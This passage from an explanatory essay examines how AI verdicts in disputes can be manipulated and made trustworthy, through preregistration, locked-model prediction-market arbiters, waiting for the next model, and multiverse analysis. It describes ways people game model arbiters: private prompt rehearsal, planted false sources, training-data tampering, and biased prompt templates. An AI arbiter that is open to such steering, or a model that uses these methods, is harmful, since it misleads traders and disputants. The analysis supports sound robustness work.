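Before collecting data, a scientist who preregisters a study writes down the hypothesis, the outcome they will measure, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test. Registries such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF) store the plan with a date, so readers can compare it with the published study.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the need to commit in advance with Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until a significant effect appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and Wansink resigned. A dated plan naming one outcome and one analysis would have let readers see that the laboratory had switched to others.

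In the congestion-charge dispute, a favourable verdict from the example arbiter has a likelihood ratio of 2.33 if the claimant committed to a single run, but only 1.20 if it is the best of five independent tries. Readers who know about the plan can also learn from a missing result. If the claimant would publish any win and hide any loss, a missing result implies a loss, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and lowers a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 30%.

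Medical trials suggest that committing in advance can have a large effect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help.

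But preregistration works only if someone compares the finished study with its plan, because researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* in *Comparing dream to reality* (2021). Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Many departures are sensible, such as accepting a smaller sample when recruitment fails, but a reader who relies on the badge without reading the plan will not know about the undisclosed ones.

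Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad method. A claimant could preregister a slanted question, a one-sided set of documents and a model whose answers are known to favor congestion charges, follow the plan exactly, and still publish a worthless verdict.

### Rehearsing before filing the plan

Preregistration protects an experiment because the data do not exist yet. But a claimant who wants a ruling on last year's traffic deaths already has the data and can already use the model. The claimant can try 240 configurations, register the one that produced a favorable verdict, and then present a repeat run as the first.

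Suppose a configuration always gives the same verdict when rerun, and different configurations err independently. A claimant who privately tries five configurations and files one that wins as the plan will win again in the official run, so committing to the plan in advance adds only the appearance of care. If the claim is false, the chance of finding a winner is still 83%, so the official verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.20.

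Earlier sections showed that many verdicts stay the same across reruns but change with the wording or the order of the sides. A claimant can therefore test different wordings and orders in private, then preregister one that gave a favorable verdict. If the private tries were only reruns of the same prompt, preregistration would still help, because a lucky result in one run would do little to predict the result of a later one.

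To stop this, something that affects the verdict has to be unknown when the claimant files the plan. It can be the evidence or the model.

### Prediction markets and their disputes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone has to decide whether it happened. Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, uses its own staff. Polymarket uses a system called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes UMA as accepting claims unless someone challenges them. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and others then have a set period, from two hours to two days, to object. About 1.5% of proposals draw an objection. When one does, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer, and those with more tokens have more votes.

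In January 2026, Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who studied how users perceive models' slant, proposed that a language model should settle disputed prediction markets. His article for a16z crypto, *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, begins with Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which traders had staked more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to Maduro and a "consensus of credible reporting" pointed to the opposition, so the market's result depended on which standard counted.

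A second dispute was over a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The contract attracted more than $200 million in trades. Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets called it a suit, but others objected that the pieces did not match and that he wore no tie. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that people proposed both "yes" and "no", and that both proposals drew challenges. The token holders voted "no". Losing traders alleged that a few large holders had controlled the result, which UMA's co-founder denied.

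The voters' financial interests are a weakness. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter had bet on the question they were deciding. Gensyn sells a competing system, but a lawsuit also alleges that Polymarket's way of settling contracts is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

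### Locking a model into the contract

Hall's design fixes the arbiter before anyone bets:

1. The person who creates the market writes the question and names an exact model version, an exact prompt and the sources the model may consult.
2. A blockchain, a shared public record whose old entries nobody can quietly alter, stores a cryptographic commitment to these choices.
3. Traders inspect the arrangement and stay out if they dislike it.
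4. When the contract ends, the named model runs with the named prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

A cryptographic commitment usually relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the owner publishes the hash, anyone who later sees the file can check that it hasn't changed. The file can stay secret until then if the owner adds random characters to it before calculating the hash, so that outsiders can't guess a short text and check their guess against the published hash.

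Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. He also advises technology companies and blockchain projects. In his article, he concedes that models make mistakes, that people may plant false stories in the sources, and that someone might tamper with a model's training data. He suggests starting with small contracts.

He argues that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its usual errors. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time when it happened and 30% of the time when it didn't. The chance of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, so 66 cents is a fair price for a contract that pays $1 on a "yes", because that price already accounts for the model's errors.

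A predictable arbiter makes the bet fair, but its verdict can still be wrong. The price is now a forecast of the model's answer, so anyone who reads it as the chance of the event will overestimate that chance by six percentage points. Hall makes the same complaint about the present system, where prices reflect both the event's probability and guesses about how the voters will rule.

Traders can also accept an unfavourable arbiter in return for a better price. The opponent of the congestion charge gets nothing in return, so they will refuse a model that is likely to rule for the charge.

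### When the commitment fixes the wrong thing

Even a procedure fully fixed in advance can produce a bad result. In one contract, traders bet on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, and the contract named the Office of Personnel Management's website as the source. According to the a16z crypto article, President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* describes a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an investor call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as "no".

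More careful wording can prevent some of these failures. For *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, an article in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the wording of 10,000 contracts on ten kinds of ambiguity, then trained a second program to predict disputes from the grades. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the program picked the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and no named source. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict disputes directly from the rules, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports. The two results are compatible because a trained program can use weak patterns that a model misses when it reads one contract at a time.

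Some terms remain unclear even when the parties agree on them in advance. In June 2026, traders with $345 million at stake disagreed over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). If the contract had named a specific model as arbiter, traders could at least have tested beforehand how it interpreted "permanent."

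### Trials of locked arbiters

Delphi, a market platform made by Gensyn, is the closest thing to a live trial of Hall's design. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that the creator of each market chooses the model before trading starts, and that nobody can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) afterwards. Delphi also has a link to a16z crypto, which led Gensyn's funding rounds of $43 million in 2023 and $16.7 million in October 2025.

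Gensyn's *Building Delphi* adds that creators write the prompt themselves and keep a stake in the market. A creator could therefore test several prompts on invented news stories, choose one that tends towards "yes", and bet on that outcome. Other traders can read the prompt, but they would have to repeat the tests to notice this. In early tests, Gensyn found that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, and it now gives creators templates with spaces for definitions, sources and difficult cases.

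Kota gave three models the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already settled. The best way of combining their answers matched Kalshi's official outcome 83.4% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. Letting the models discuss their answers reduced that to about 76%, because models switched from right answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. That leaves an accuracy of about 71% on the rest, which Kota suggests sending to people. The models were small or old, and current ones would probably score higher.

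Wen and colleagues chose harder cases, 259 Polymarket contracts that had been challenged. Five models with web search agreed with UMA's final ruling between 71% and 90% of the time. Agreement measures how well the models imitate UMA's token holders, whose rulings people were complaining about. For example, a model that called Zelensky's outfit a suit would be marked wrong because UMA ruled that it wasn't one.

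### A locked model with a human appeal

Gensyn proposes letting a vote overturn the model, but only by a large majority. Let *ε* be the chance that the model is wrong and *α* the share of votes needed to overturn it. When the model is right, an attacker needs a share of *α* to replace its answer. When it is wrong, an attacker who profits from the error needs only slightly more than 1 − *α* to block the correction. Gensyn weights the ease of each attack by how often the chance arises, and takes the larger of

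(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*

as the system's vulnerability. The two are equal when *α* = 1 − *ε*, which gives a vulnerability of *ε*(1 − *ε*). With a 5% error rate, overturning the model should take 95% of the vote, and the vulnerability is 4.75%. If people with bets can influence the first answer, as they can at UMA, the error rate could be anything. The best threshold is then a simple majority, and the vulnerability is 50%.

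This is a good argument for an arbiter whose verdict doesn't depend on who has bet on what. But the 5% is an average, and a model's errors are easier to find when everyone can test it beforehand. Once someone finds a question the model reliably gets wrong, the 95% threshold lets anyone with just over 5% of the votes protect the wrong answer. Gensyn acknowledges that models' errors follow patterns an attacker can learn, and recommends checking a model on old questions first.

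### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues keep the model unknown until the plan is fixed. A researcher develops the procedure on existing models and files a public plan, which includes a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the plan on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can have rehearsed on that model, because it wasn't available when the plan was filed.

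The team tested this on the peer reviews and food diaries described earlier, where any effect would be false. For the reviews, the researchers counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of the 100 texts "AI". For the diaries, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of consecutive days. An unscrupulous researcher would want the second day to come out lower, as if a diet programme had started in between. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs, so the researchers counted a false result if a model judged it lower in at least 53% of them.

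Each task used 11 configurations, including a plain question, a request to consider evidence for the wanted answer, suggestive wording, a few worked examples, a description of the diet programme as promising, different sampling settings, and requests containing ten items. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released the 20 models between August 2025 and May 2026.

Whenever a configuration gave a false result on one model, the researchers checked it on the next model that gave usable answers. The false result did not recur in 17 of 23 cases with the peer reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 with the diaries (72.7%).

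Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by filing a plan on 25 March 2026, when 14 of the models were already available. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had given a false result on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them no longer did so on Grok. According to a footnote, GPT-5.4 was not on the plan's list of existing models. This departure from the plan did not make the result look better, because with GPT-5.3 as the starting point, none of five false results carried over.

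The researchers tested several ways of beating the rule. A researcher who filed whichever configuration looked most promising on past models would still have failed at least 60% of the time. One who limited the plan to a single company's models would have failed at least half the time, although those samples are small. The rule also did not screen out real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55–95% of pairs, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

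Someone filing a plan on a random day in the study period would have had a short wait, with a median of 10.3 days and an average of 14.5. The longest gap was 49 days, from 17 December 2025 to 4 February 2026.

### Does manipulation fail to transfer?

The base rate may explain the two percentages, which seem to show that a trick that works on one model usually stops working on the next. Across all models, 44 of 184 usable results with the diaries (24%) reached the 53% threshold. If each result were unrelated to the one before, a false result would fail to recur 76% of the time. The observed figure was 72.7%, so manipulation carried over about as often as chance predicts.

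Most of the 44 results that reached 53% probably don't reflect successful manipulation. Flipping a coin for each of the 100 pairs would produce a score of 53% or more on 31% of attempts, which is more often than the models did. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for conventional statistical significance. They chose the lower threshold of 53% so that the study could detect small shifts.

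With the peer reviews, 23 of 197 results crossed the threshold, so unrelated results would fail to recur 88% of the time. Only 73.9% failed to recur, so false results recurred about twice as often as chance predicts. Four of the six that recurred came from requests containing ten reviews at once, so that format may have caused the same error in several models. With only 23 cases, part of the difference could also be luck.

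Committing to the procedure in advance protects mainly by stopping a researcher from trying configurations until one gives the desired result. Of the 18 models that gave usable answers about the diaries, 15 produced a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher free to try them all could have published a false finding with 83% of the models, compared with 24% for one who had to choose a single configuration blindly. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about a researcher who waits for a newer model without committing to a procedure. Four of the six models released after their plan still gave a false result with at least one configuration.

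These figures come from sets of 100 judgments, and a single ruling may carry over to the next model much more often. In the Kleros experiment, the newer version of Claude repeated 84 of the 85 rulings that its predecessor had made for the company, but only 4 of the 14 for the customer. The company could have tested its case on the old version and filed a plan to use the next one with little risk. Similarly, a congestion-charge claimant who knows that current models favour such charges doesn't need to search for clever wording. Waiting for the next model stops a claimant from exploiting one model's quirks, but it can't remove a leaning that successive models share.

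### A known model or an unknown one

The three kinds of commitment differ in what remains unknown when someone makes them:

| Commitment | Already known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered experiment | Method | Data |
| Hall's locked contract | Model, prompt and permitted sources | The event and the reports about it |
| Plan for the next model | Prompt and, often, the data | Model |

Both sides can test a known model, learn its tendencies and object to it before they commit. That works reasonably well for a dispute about a future event, because nobody can test the model on next month's news. It works badly for a dispute about a past event, such as last year's traffic deaths, because each side can run the complete dispute through the model in private, and whoever loses will refuse to sign. If one side signs without testing, the other may have already practiced its case on the model.

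An unknown model removes that advantage, but it may turn out to be unsuitable. Two of Google's models gave so few usable answers about the food diaries that the researchers had to exclude both models. A new model may also be less accurate, or apply a stricter burden of proof, as the newer Claude did in the Kleros cases. The plan can require a minimum score on some test, but it must set that score beforehand, or a claimant who loses can declare the model unsuitable and wait for another.

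If the dispute over the congestion charge is about its first year, waiting for the next model is the better choice. If the disputants can wait for the second year's figures, they could commit to a current model now, since neither side knows what those figures will be. They would still have to agree on what else the model reads.

### Ways around a commitment

A claimant can file many plans in private and reveal only the one that wins. If five plans use different wordings and their results are independent, the revealed verdict's likelihood ratio is again 1.20. A hash doesn't prevent this, because it proves that a plan existed on a certain date, not that it was the only one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that OSF makes plans public after a delay, but a claimant could still use several registries or a friend's account. In a dispute between two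 people, a simpler remedy is for both to sign a single public plan.

A two-year contract may outlast the model version it names, and only the company that owns a closed model can keep it running. Using an open model avoids this problem because anyone can store a copy. A plan to use a future model may also fail, since a company may stop releasing the kind of model the plan describes. Thomas and colleagues advise stating in the plan what to do if a model family is discontinued. A long contract could likewise name a substitute model.

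The sources can change too. Hall mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to affect the result. In April 2026, a reading from one airport sensor in Paris settled a bet on the temperature, although it contradicted every other weather source in the city. According to Gensyn, one trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone physically tampered with the sensor. For past events, the disputants can put every document in one file, publish its hash and switch off the model's web search. For future events, they can name several independent sources and say what happens if those disagree.

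Finally, someone has to show which model ran. A screenshot can't do this, and rerunning the prompt may not either. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that Hall's design leaves this gap, because a losing trader could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite answer. The article describes a remedy from EigenAI, a company that reports identical output in all 10,000 of its test runs. The method controls the order in which numbers are added, as Thinking Machines Lab's does, and also requires identical chips. A result stands unless someone challenges it. If someone does, independent checkers repeat the run on secure hardware, and the original operator loses a deposit if their output differs.

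Delphi offers something similar, but only for open models that run in Gensyn's own environment. Outsiders can't repeat a closed model's run this way because they don't have its weights. They have to trust the company's version label, and a neutral person has to run the prompt.

### A sample commitment

Thomas and colleagues publish a template for scientists, and much of it suits a dispute between two people. A plan for the congestion-charge dispute might read as follows:

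- The claimant and the opponent both sign this plan and publish it on 11 January. Neither has filed another plan on this question.
- The question is "Is it more likely than not that the congestion charge reduced traffic deaths across the whole city in its first year?" The arbiter must answer "yes", "no" or "the evidence cannot settle it".
- The file contains ten years of traffic deaths in the city, the national report on similar cities, and a case of up to 500 words from each side. Its hash appears below. Web search stays off.
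- Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are eligible companies. The panel consists of the first general-purpose chat model that each releases after 11 January, until three companies have supplied one. Small and specialised versions do not count.
- Each model first judges ten practice files, five of which contain a planted error. The files and their answers accompany this plan. A model that gets fewer than eight right drops out, and the next eligible release from any company not already on the panel takes its place.
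- A person whom both sides have named runs each model ten times at its default settings, with each side's case first in five of the runs. Every run starts a new session with no stored notes.
- An answer outside the three options gets one rerun, and then counts as "the evidence cannot settle it".
- A model's verdict is the answer it gives at least seven times. If no answer reaches seven, its verdict is "the evidence cannot settle it". The panel rules for a side only if at least two models do.
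- If a company withdraws a model before its ten runs are complete, the replacement rule for failed models applies. If the panel is still incomplete on 30 June, there is no verdict.
- The person running the models publishes every prompt and reply within a week of the last run, whoever wins, and lists any departure from this plan.

The procedure takes 30 runs on the dispute itself, plus the practice files. Waiting for three companies to each release a model would take longer than the ten-day median wait for one model. For example, a wait starting on 25 March 2026 would have lasted until 24 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after releases by xAI and Anthropic.

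If each model had the example arbiter's rates of 70% and 30%, and their errors were independent, a majority for the claimant would have a likelihood ratio of 0.784/0.216, or 3.6. If the models always agreed in half of all disputes, the ratio would be 2.9. An undecided reader would then put the chance that the claimant is right at 74% to 78%, a modest change for a month's wait. The screenshot that started the dispute may have been the best of five or ten tries, in which case it would have moved the same reader to only 51% to 55%.

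## What does running every reasonable version of the question show?

Committing to a procedure in advance stops a claimant from picking the most favorable of many verdicts, but it shows readers the result for only one version of the question. The sample plan for the congestion-charge dispute fixed one wording and one file of documents, and an equally sensible wording or file might have produced the opposite verdict. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of the question, so readers can see which choices the verdict depends on.

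### How the method works on data

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), by the researchers who ran the "When I'm Sixty-Four" experiment, describes a three-step version of the method. A specification is one complete set of choices for analysing the data. Researchers first list all the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. They then run them all, or a random sample if there are too many, and plot the results in order of size, marking the choices that produced each one. Finally, they test whether the results as a whole differ from what chance would produce.

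The three researchers tried this on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Critics had already published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five choices, such as which storms to exclude as outliers and whether to rate each name's femininity or classify it as male or female. Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 specifications (98.6%), as originally predicted, but only 37 estimates were statistically significant.

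To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which broke any link between names and deaths. They then ran every specification on each shuffled data set. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled sets, and agreement on direction was at least 98.6% in about 16% of them.

Analyses of the same data tend to agree whether or not there is a real effect. In a second example, employers had received fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names, and distinctively Black names got fewer calls back in all 90 specifications. The researchers' figures imply that all 90 would also agree on a direction in about a quarter of shuffled data sets. The finding held up because of the size of the gap. The median was 3.1 percentage points, and fewer than one shuffle in 500 produced a median that large.

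### The congestion-charge dispute in 96 versions

To apply the method to a verdict, the disputants first decide what every version will have in common. Here that is the claim that the charge reduced traffic deaths across the whole city in its first year, the standard of "more likely than not", and a short case from each side. The claimant's case is labelled "Side A" and the opponent's "Side B". The disputants then list the choices that have more than one reasonable option:

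- four wordings with the same meaning, such as "Did the charge probably reduce traffic deaths?" and "Would there probably have been more traffic deaths without the charge?";
- two orders of the sides;
- three models from different companies;
- two sets of documents, with the city's figures either alone or alongside the national report on similar cities;
- two forms of answer, either a choice of "yes", "no" and "the evidence cannot settle it", or a score from 0 to 100, with 40 to 60 counting as unsettled.

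These make 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 configurations, and five runs of each make 480 runs in total. A configuration's verdict is the answer that at least three of its five runs give, or "unsettled" if no answer appears that often.

In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) suggest including a version only if a researcher could defend it had it been the only one they ran. They apply this test to whole combinations of options, because two sensible options may not work together. For example, "Which side is right?" is a reasonable question, but a score from 0 to 100 doesn't answer it unless the prompt says which side a high score favours.

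Suppose the claimant wins 52 of the 96 configurations (54%), the opponent wins 26 (27%), and 18 are unsettled (19%). The claimant could truthfully post that most versions gave a favourable verdict. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how often the claimant wins under the most and least favourable options for each choice.

| Choice | Most favourable option | Least favourable option | Gap |
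|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 88% (city figures alone) | 21% (with national report) | 67 points |
| Model | 69% | 41% | 28 points |
| Wording | 63% | 46% | 17 points |
| Order of the sides | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Form of answer | 56% | 52% | 4 points |

The comparisons are fair because each option appears equally often with every combination of the others. Including the national report affects the verdict far more than any other choice. With it in the file, the claimant wins 10 of 48 configurations, the opponent wins 24, and 14 are unsettled. If six of the claimant's ten wins come from the same model, that model may also lean toward the claimant.

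A table like this can hide a wording that helps the claimant on one model and hurts the claimant on another, because its average effect may look small. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses a design that can detect such combinations. The researchers collected 100 outputs for each of 120 pairs of model and prompt, then divided the variation in originality into parts due to the model, the prompt, the particular pairing, and chance differences between reruns. Five runs per configuration allow a rougher version of the same calculation.

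The claimant should also report runs that fail. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of methods for studying text, found that technical failures were much more common than the published literature suggests and that several language models ignored the required output format. If an arbiter breaks the format mainly when it qualifies its answer, dropping those runs would make its verdicts look more decisive than they were.

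### Two comparison runs

The claimant can rerun all 96 configurations with the labels "Side A" and "Side B" swapped and nothing else changed. An arbiter that judged only the content would rule for the same case as before. If the claimant loses ten of its original 52 wins and gains four new ones, its total falls to 46 and the reversal rate is at least 14 in 96, or 15%. The claimant should publish both totals. Some of those 14 verdicts might have changed on an ordinary rerun, so it also helps to repeat the original 96 without the swap.

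Exchanging the labels doesn't show how often a false claim would win. The closest equivalent to shuffling the hurricanes' names is to take figures from 20 similar cities that never had a congestion charge, tell the arbiter that each had introduced one, and rewrite each side's case to fit the new figures. Any ruling that the charge reduced deaths would then be wrong.

Suppose the claimant's side wins at least 52 configurations in nine of the 20 cities. Then 52 wins is an ordinary result for a city where the charge did nothing, and should hardly change a reader's mind. This is plausible in the example, because deaths fell by 15% in similar cities without a charge and by 16% in the claimant's city.

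The comparison assumes that any of the other 20 cities could just as easily have been the one that introduced the charge. If the real city introduced it after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen anyway, so the other cities should also be ones that had just had a bad year. The full test takes 9,600 runs, but even two or three of the other cities could be enough to show that an arbiter credits the charge with every fall in deaths.

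### Which choices matter varies by model

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much the results of simulated societies depend on small design choices. In one experiment, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The researchers described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran 30 games with each format.

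GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made almost no difference. Changing how the game's history was presented usually changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by less than ten points.

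These figures describe players in a game, and an arbiter may react differently to the same changes. Ye and colleagues also varied only one choice at a time, so their experiment can't show how format and other choices combine. But it suggests that disputants shouldn't leave a choice off the list just because it looks trivial or made no difference with another model.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish changes that should affect a result from changes that shouldn't. If the result depends on a relevant condition, the claim holds only under that condition, but if it depends on formatting, it may reflect the software more than society. In the congestion-charge dispute, the national report should affect a good arbiter's verdict, but the order in which it reads the cases should not. An eight-point gap between orders is therefore a fault, even though it is much smaller than the effect of the report.

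### Why 90% agreement is not a 90% chance of being right

Suppose 86 of the 96 configurations, or 90%, had favoured the claimant. The 96 results would not be independent, because the configurations share three models, the same evidence and many of the same errors.

If those errors were as correlated as the errors in the nine-model panel described earlier, the 96 configurations would provide about as much evidence as 2.5 independent votes. The real number is probably lower, since two configurations of the same model should make more similar errors than two different models do.

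Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as if they were independent. The usual formula for an opinion poll would give a 54% share from 480 runs a margin of error of about 4.5 points, but that formula assumes 480 independent respondents, and these runs came from only three models.

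A reader needs to know how often true claims get such strong agreement and how often false ones do. If 60% of true claims and 25% of false ones reach 90% agreement, the likelihood ratio is 2.4, and a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 71%. One verdict from the example arbiter would move them almost as far.

The food-diary experiment by Thomas and colleagues shows that versions can agree on an effect that isn't there. The second day was lower in calories in 49 of the 100 pairs. With GPT-5.4, all 11 versions put the figure between 51% and 56%, while with Claude Sonnet 4.5, none put it above 50%. Someone who ran every version on GPT-5.4 alone could have reported unanimous support for a diet programme that didn't exist, though five of the 11 versions were only one point above 50%.

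### Padding the list

Thomas and colleagues reject robustness checks as a safeguard against p-hacking. They argue that researchers can choose which checks to run and report, and that stability across a hand-picked set "places no bound on the error" across all possible versions.

The 96-configuration example is easy to manipulate in this way. Without adding any evidence about traffic deaths, the claimant could add two more sets of documents that omit the national report, such as the city's figures with a consultant's summary and the same figures with press cuttings. If the arbiter rules on them as it did on the original figures, the claimant would win 136 of 192 configurations, or 71%. The opponent could instead cut the claimant's share to 38% by adding two sets that include the report, again with no new evidence.

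Simonsohn and colleagues exclude duplicates for this reason, but someone still has to decide what counts as a duplicate. They accept that experts will draw up different lists, and argue that selective reporting is harder to hide in a set of analyses than in a single result. This defence is fair, because an opponent who reads a published list can see that three of its four files omit the national report, which a screenshot would not show.

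Choosing versions at random answers part of the objection about bounds. The disputants could collect several hundred paraphrases of the question, have a neutral person check that each keeps the meaning, and draw 59 at random. If all 59 produce the same verdict, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the paraphrases would produce a different one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This limits how much the verdict depends on wording, but not the chance that the whole collection produces the wrong verdict.

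No list of reasonable versions can cover everything. *Making Uncertainty Visible*, for example, found that switching between language models could change a study's estimates, but did not systematically vary the prompts.

### Versions that don't belong together

A long list of versions can also hide a good answer among bad ones. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn that researchers often treat options as interchangeable when one is clearly better. If a study has five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 combinations uses the better option throughout, so the average mostly reflects combinations with at least one worse option.

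Del Giudice and Gangestad cite a study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology that used more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. They estimate that a single question from one 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of 0.14, compared with 0.80 for all 25 items together. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is signal rather than noise. Adding thousands of noisy measures made the analysis look more thorough but made a real effect harder to find.

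They recommend pooling results only across options that researchers have good reason to consider equivalent. If one option is better, researchers should use it. If nobody knows whether one is better, researchers can run both but should treat the results as exploratory.

The results should clearly be pooled across the order of the sides, but it isn't clear that they should be pooled across the documents, because the national report bears directly on what would have happened without the charge. If the cities in the report are a fair comparison, the right figure for the claimant's share is 21%, and the overall figure of 54% mixes results from a good file with results from a worse one. The claimant might object that those cities had also lowered their speed limits. Until the disputants settle whether the comparison is fair, they should report the two shares separately.

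The list shouldn't include questions with different meanings. Suppose the claimant adds "Did traffic deaths fall after the charge began?" as a fifth wording. All 24 new configurations should return "yes". That would raise the claimant's total to 76 of 120, or 63%, without supporting the disputed claim.

Even with a clean list, counting each version equally is arbitrary. If the claimant publishes the results for each option, readers can apply their own weights. For example, a reader who gives the fuller file nine-tenths of the weight would put the claimant's share at about 28%. Statistical tests on the whole set raise a similar difficulty. The developers of specr, a program for drawing specification curves, hesitated to add such a test because they were unsure when it was appropriate, according to R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*.

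### Letting both sides write the list

The best way to guard against a hand-picked list of versions is to have the opponent pick half of it. In *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a test together. Short and colleagues describe a related practice, cooperative forking-paths analysis, in which several experts jointly decide which versions to run. They also advise researchers to preregister the list and how they chose it.

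In the congestion-charge dispute, each side could nominate the same number of wordings and document sets before anyone runs the model. A neutral person would remove duplicates and any wording that changes the meaning of the question, and both sides would sign the final list.

Each side will nominate versions it expects to win. If both choose well, the combined share will be close to 50% whether or not the charge worked. The claimant's share of the opponent's versions is much more informative. Suppose the claimant nominates the city's figures alone and the opponent nominates the file with the national report. The claimant then wins 88% of their own versions and 21% of the opponent's. Winning 70% of the opponent's versions would have been far stronger evidence, because the opponent chose them to make that unlikely.

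A side has a weak case if the analyses it considers valid don't support its claim, whatever analyses the other side proposes. Simonsohn and colleagues make this point about the hurricane study. The critics and the original researchers disagreed about which analyses were valid, but readers didn't have to take sides, because the effect usually wasn't statistically significant even when the analysis kept the original storms and treated damage in the original way.

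If each side wins on its own list of versions, the two sides disagree about what should count as evidence, and running more versions won't help. The people disputing the congestion charge would at least know that their disagreement isn't about the wording of the question, and they would do better to argue about whether the cities in the national report are a fair comparison.

A joint list still has weaknesses. Both sides can test their nominations privately on current models, so they may want to sign the list and then run it on models released later. All the models may also share an error that neither side thought to test for. Finally, the opponent may refuse to take part. The claimant can then publish the proposed list, invite anyone who disagrees to add versions by a fixed date, and start the runs after that date.

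## What should someone who publishes an AI verdict disclose?

Most people will ask a chatbot a question and share the answer if they like it, without first signing a joint plan or running 96 configurations. Readers can still judge roughly how much weight the verdict deserves if the person sharing it reports how they got it. Researchers and arbitration specialists have already proposed reporting rules for language models, but each set leaves out choices that matter in a public dispute.

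### Checklists for researchers

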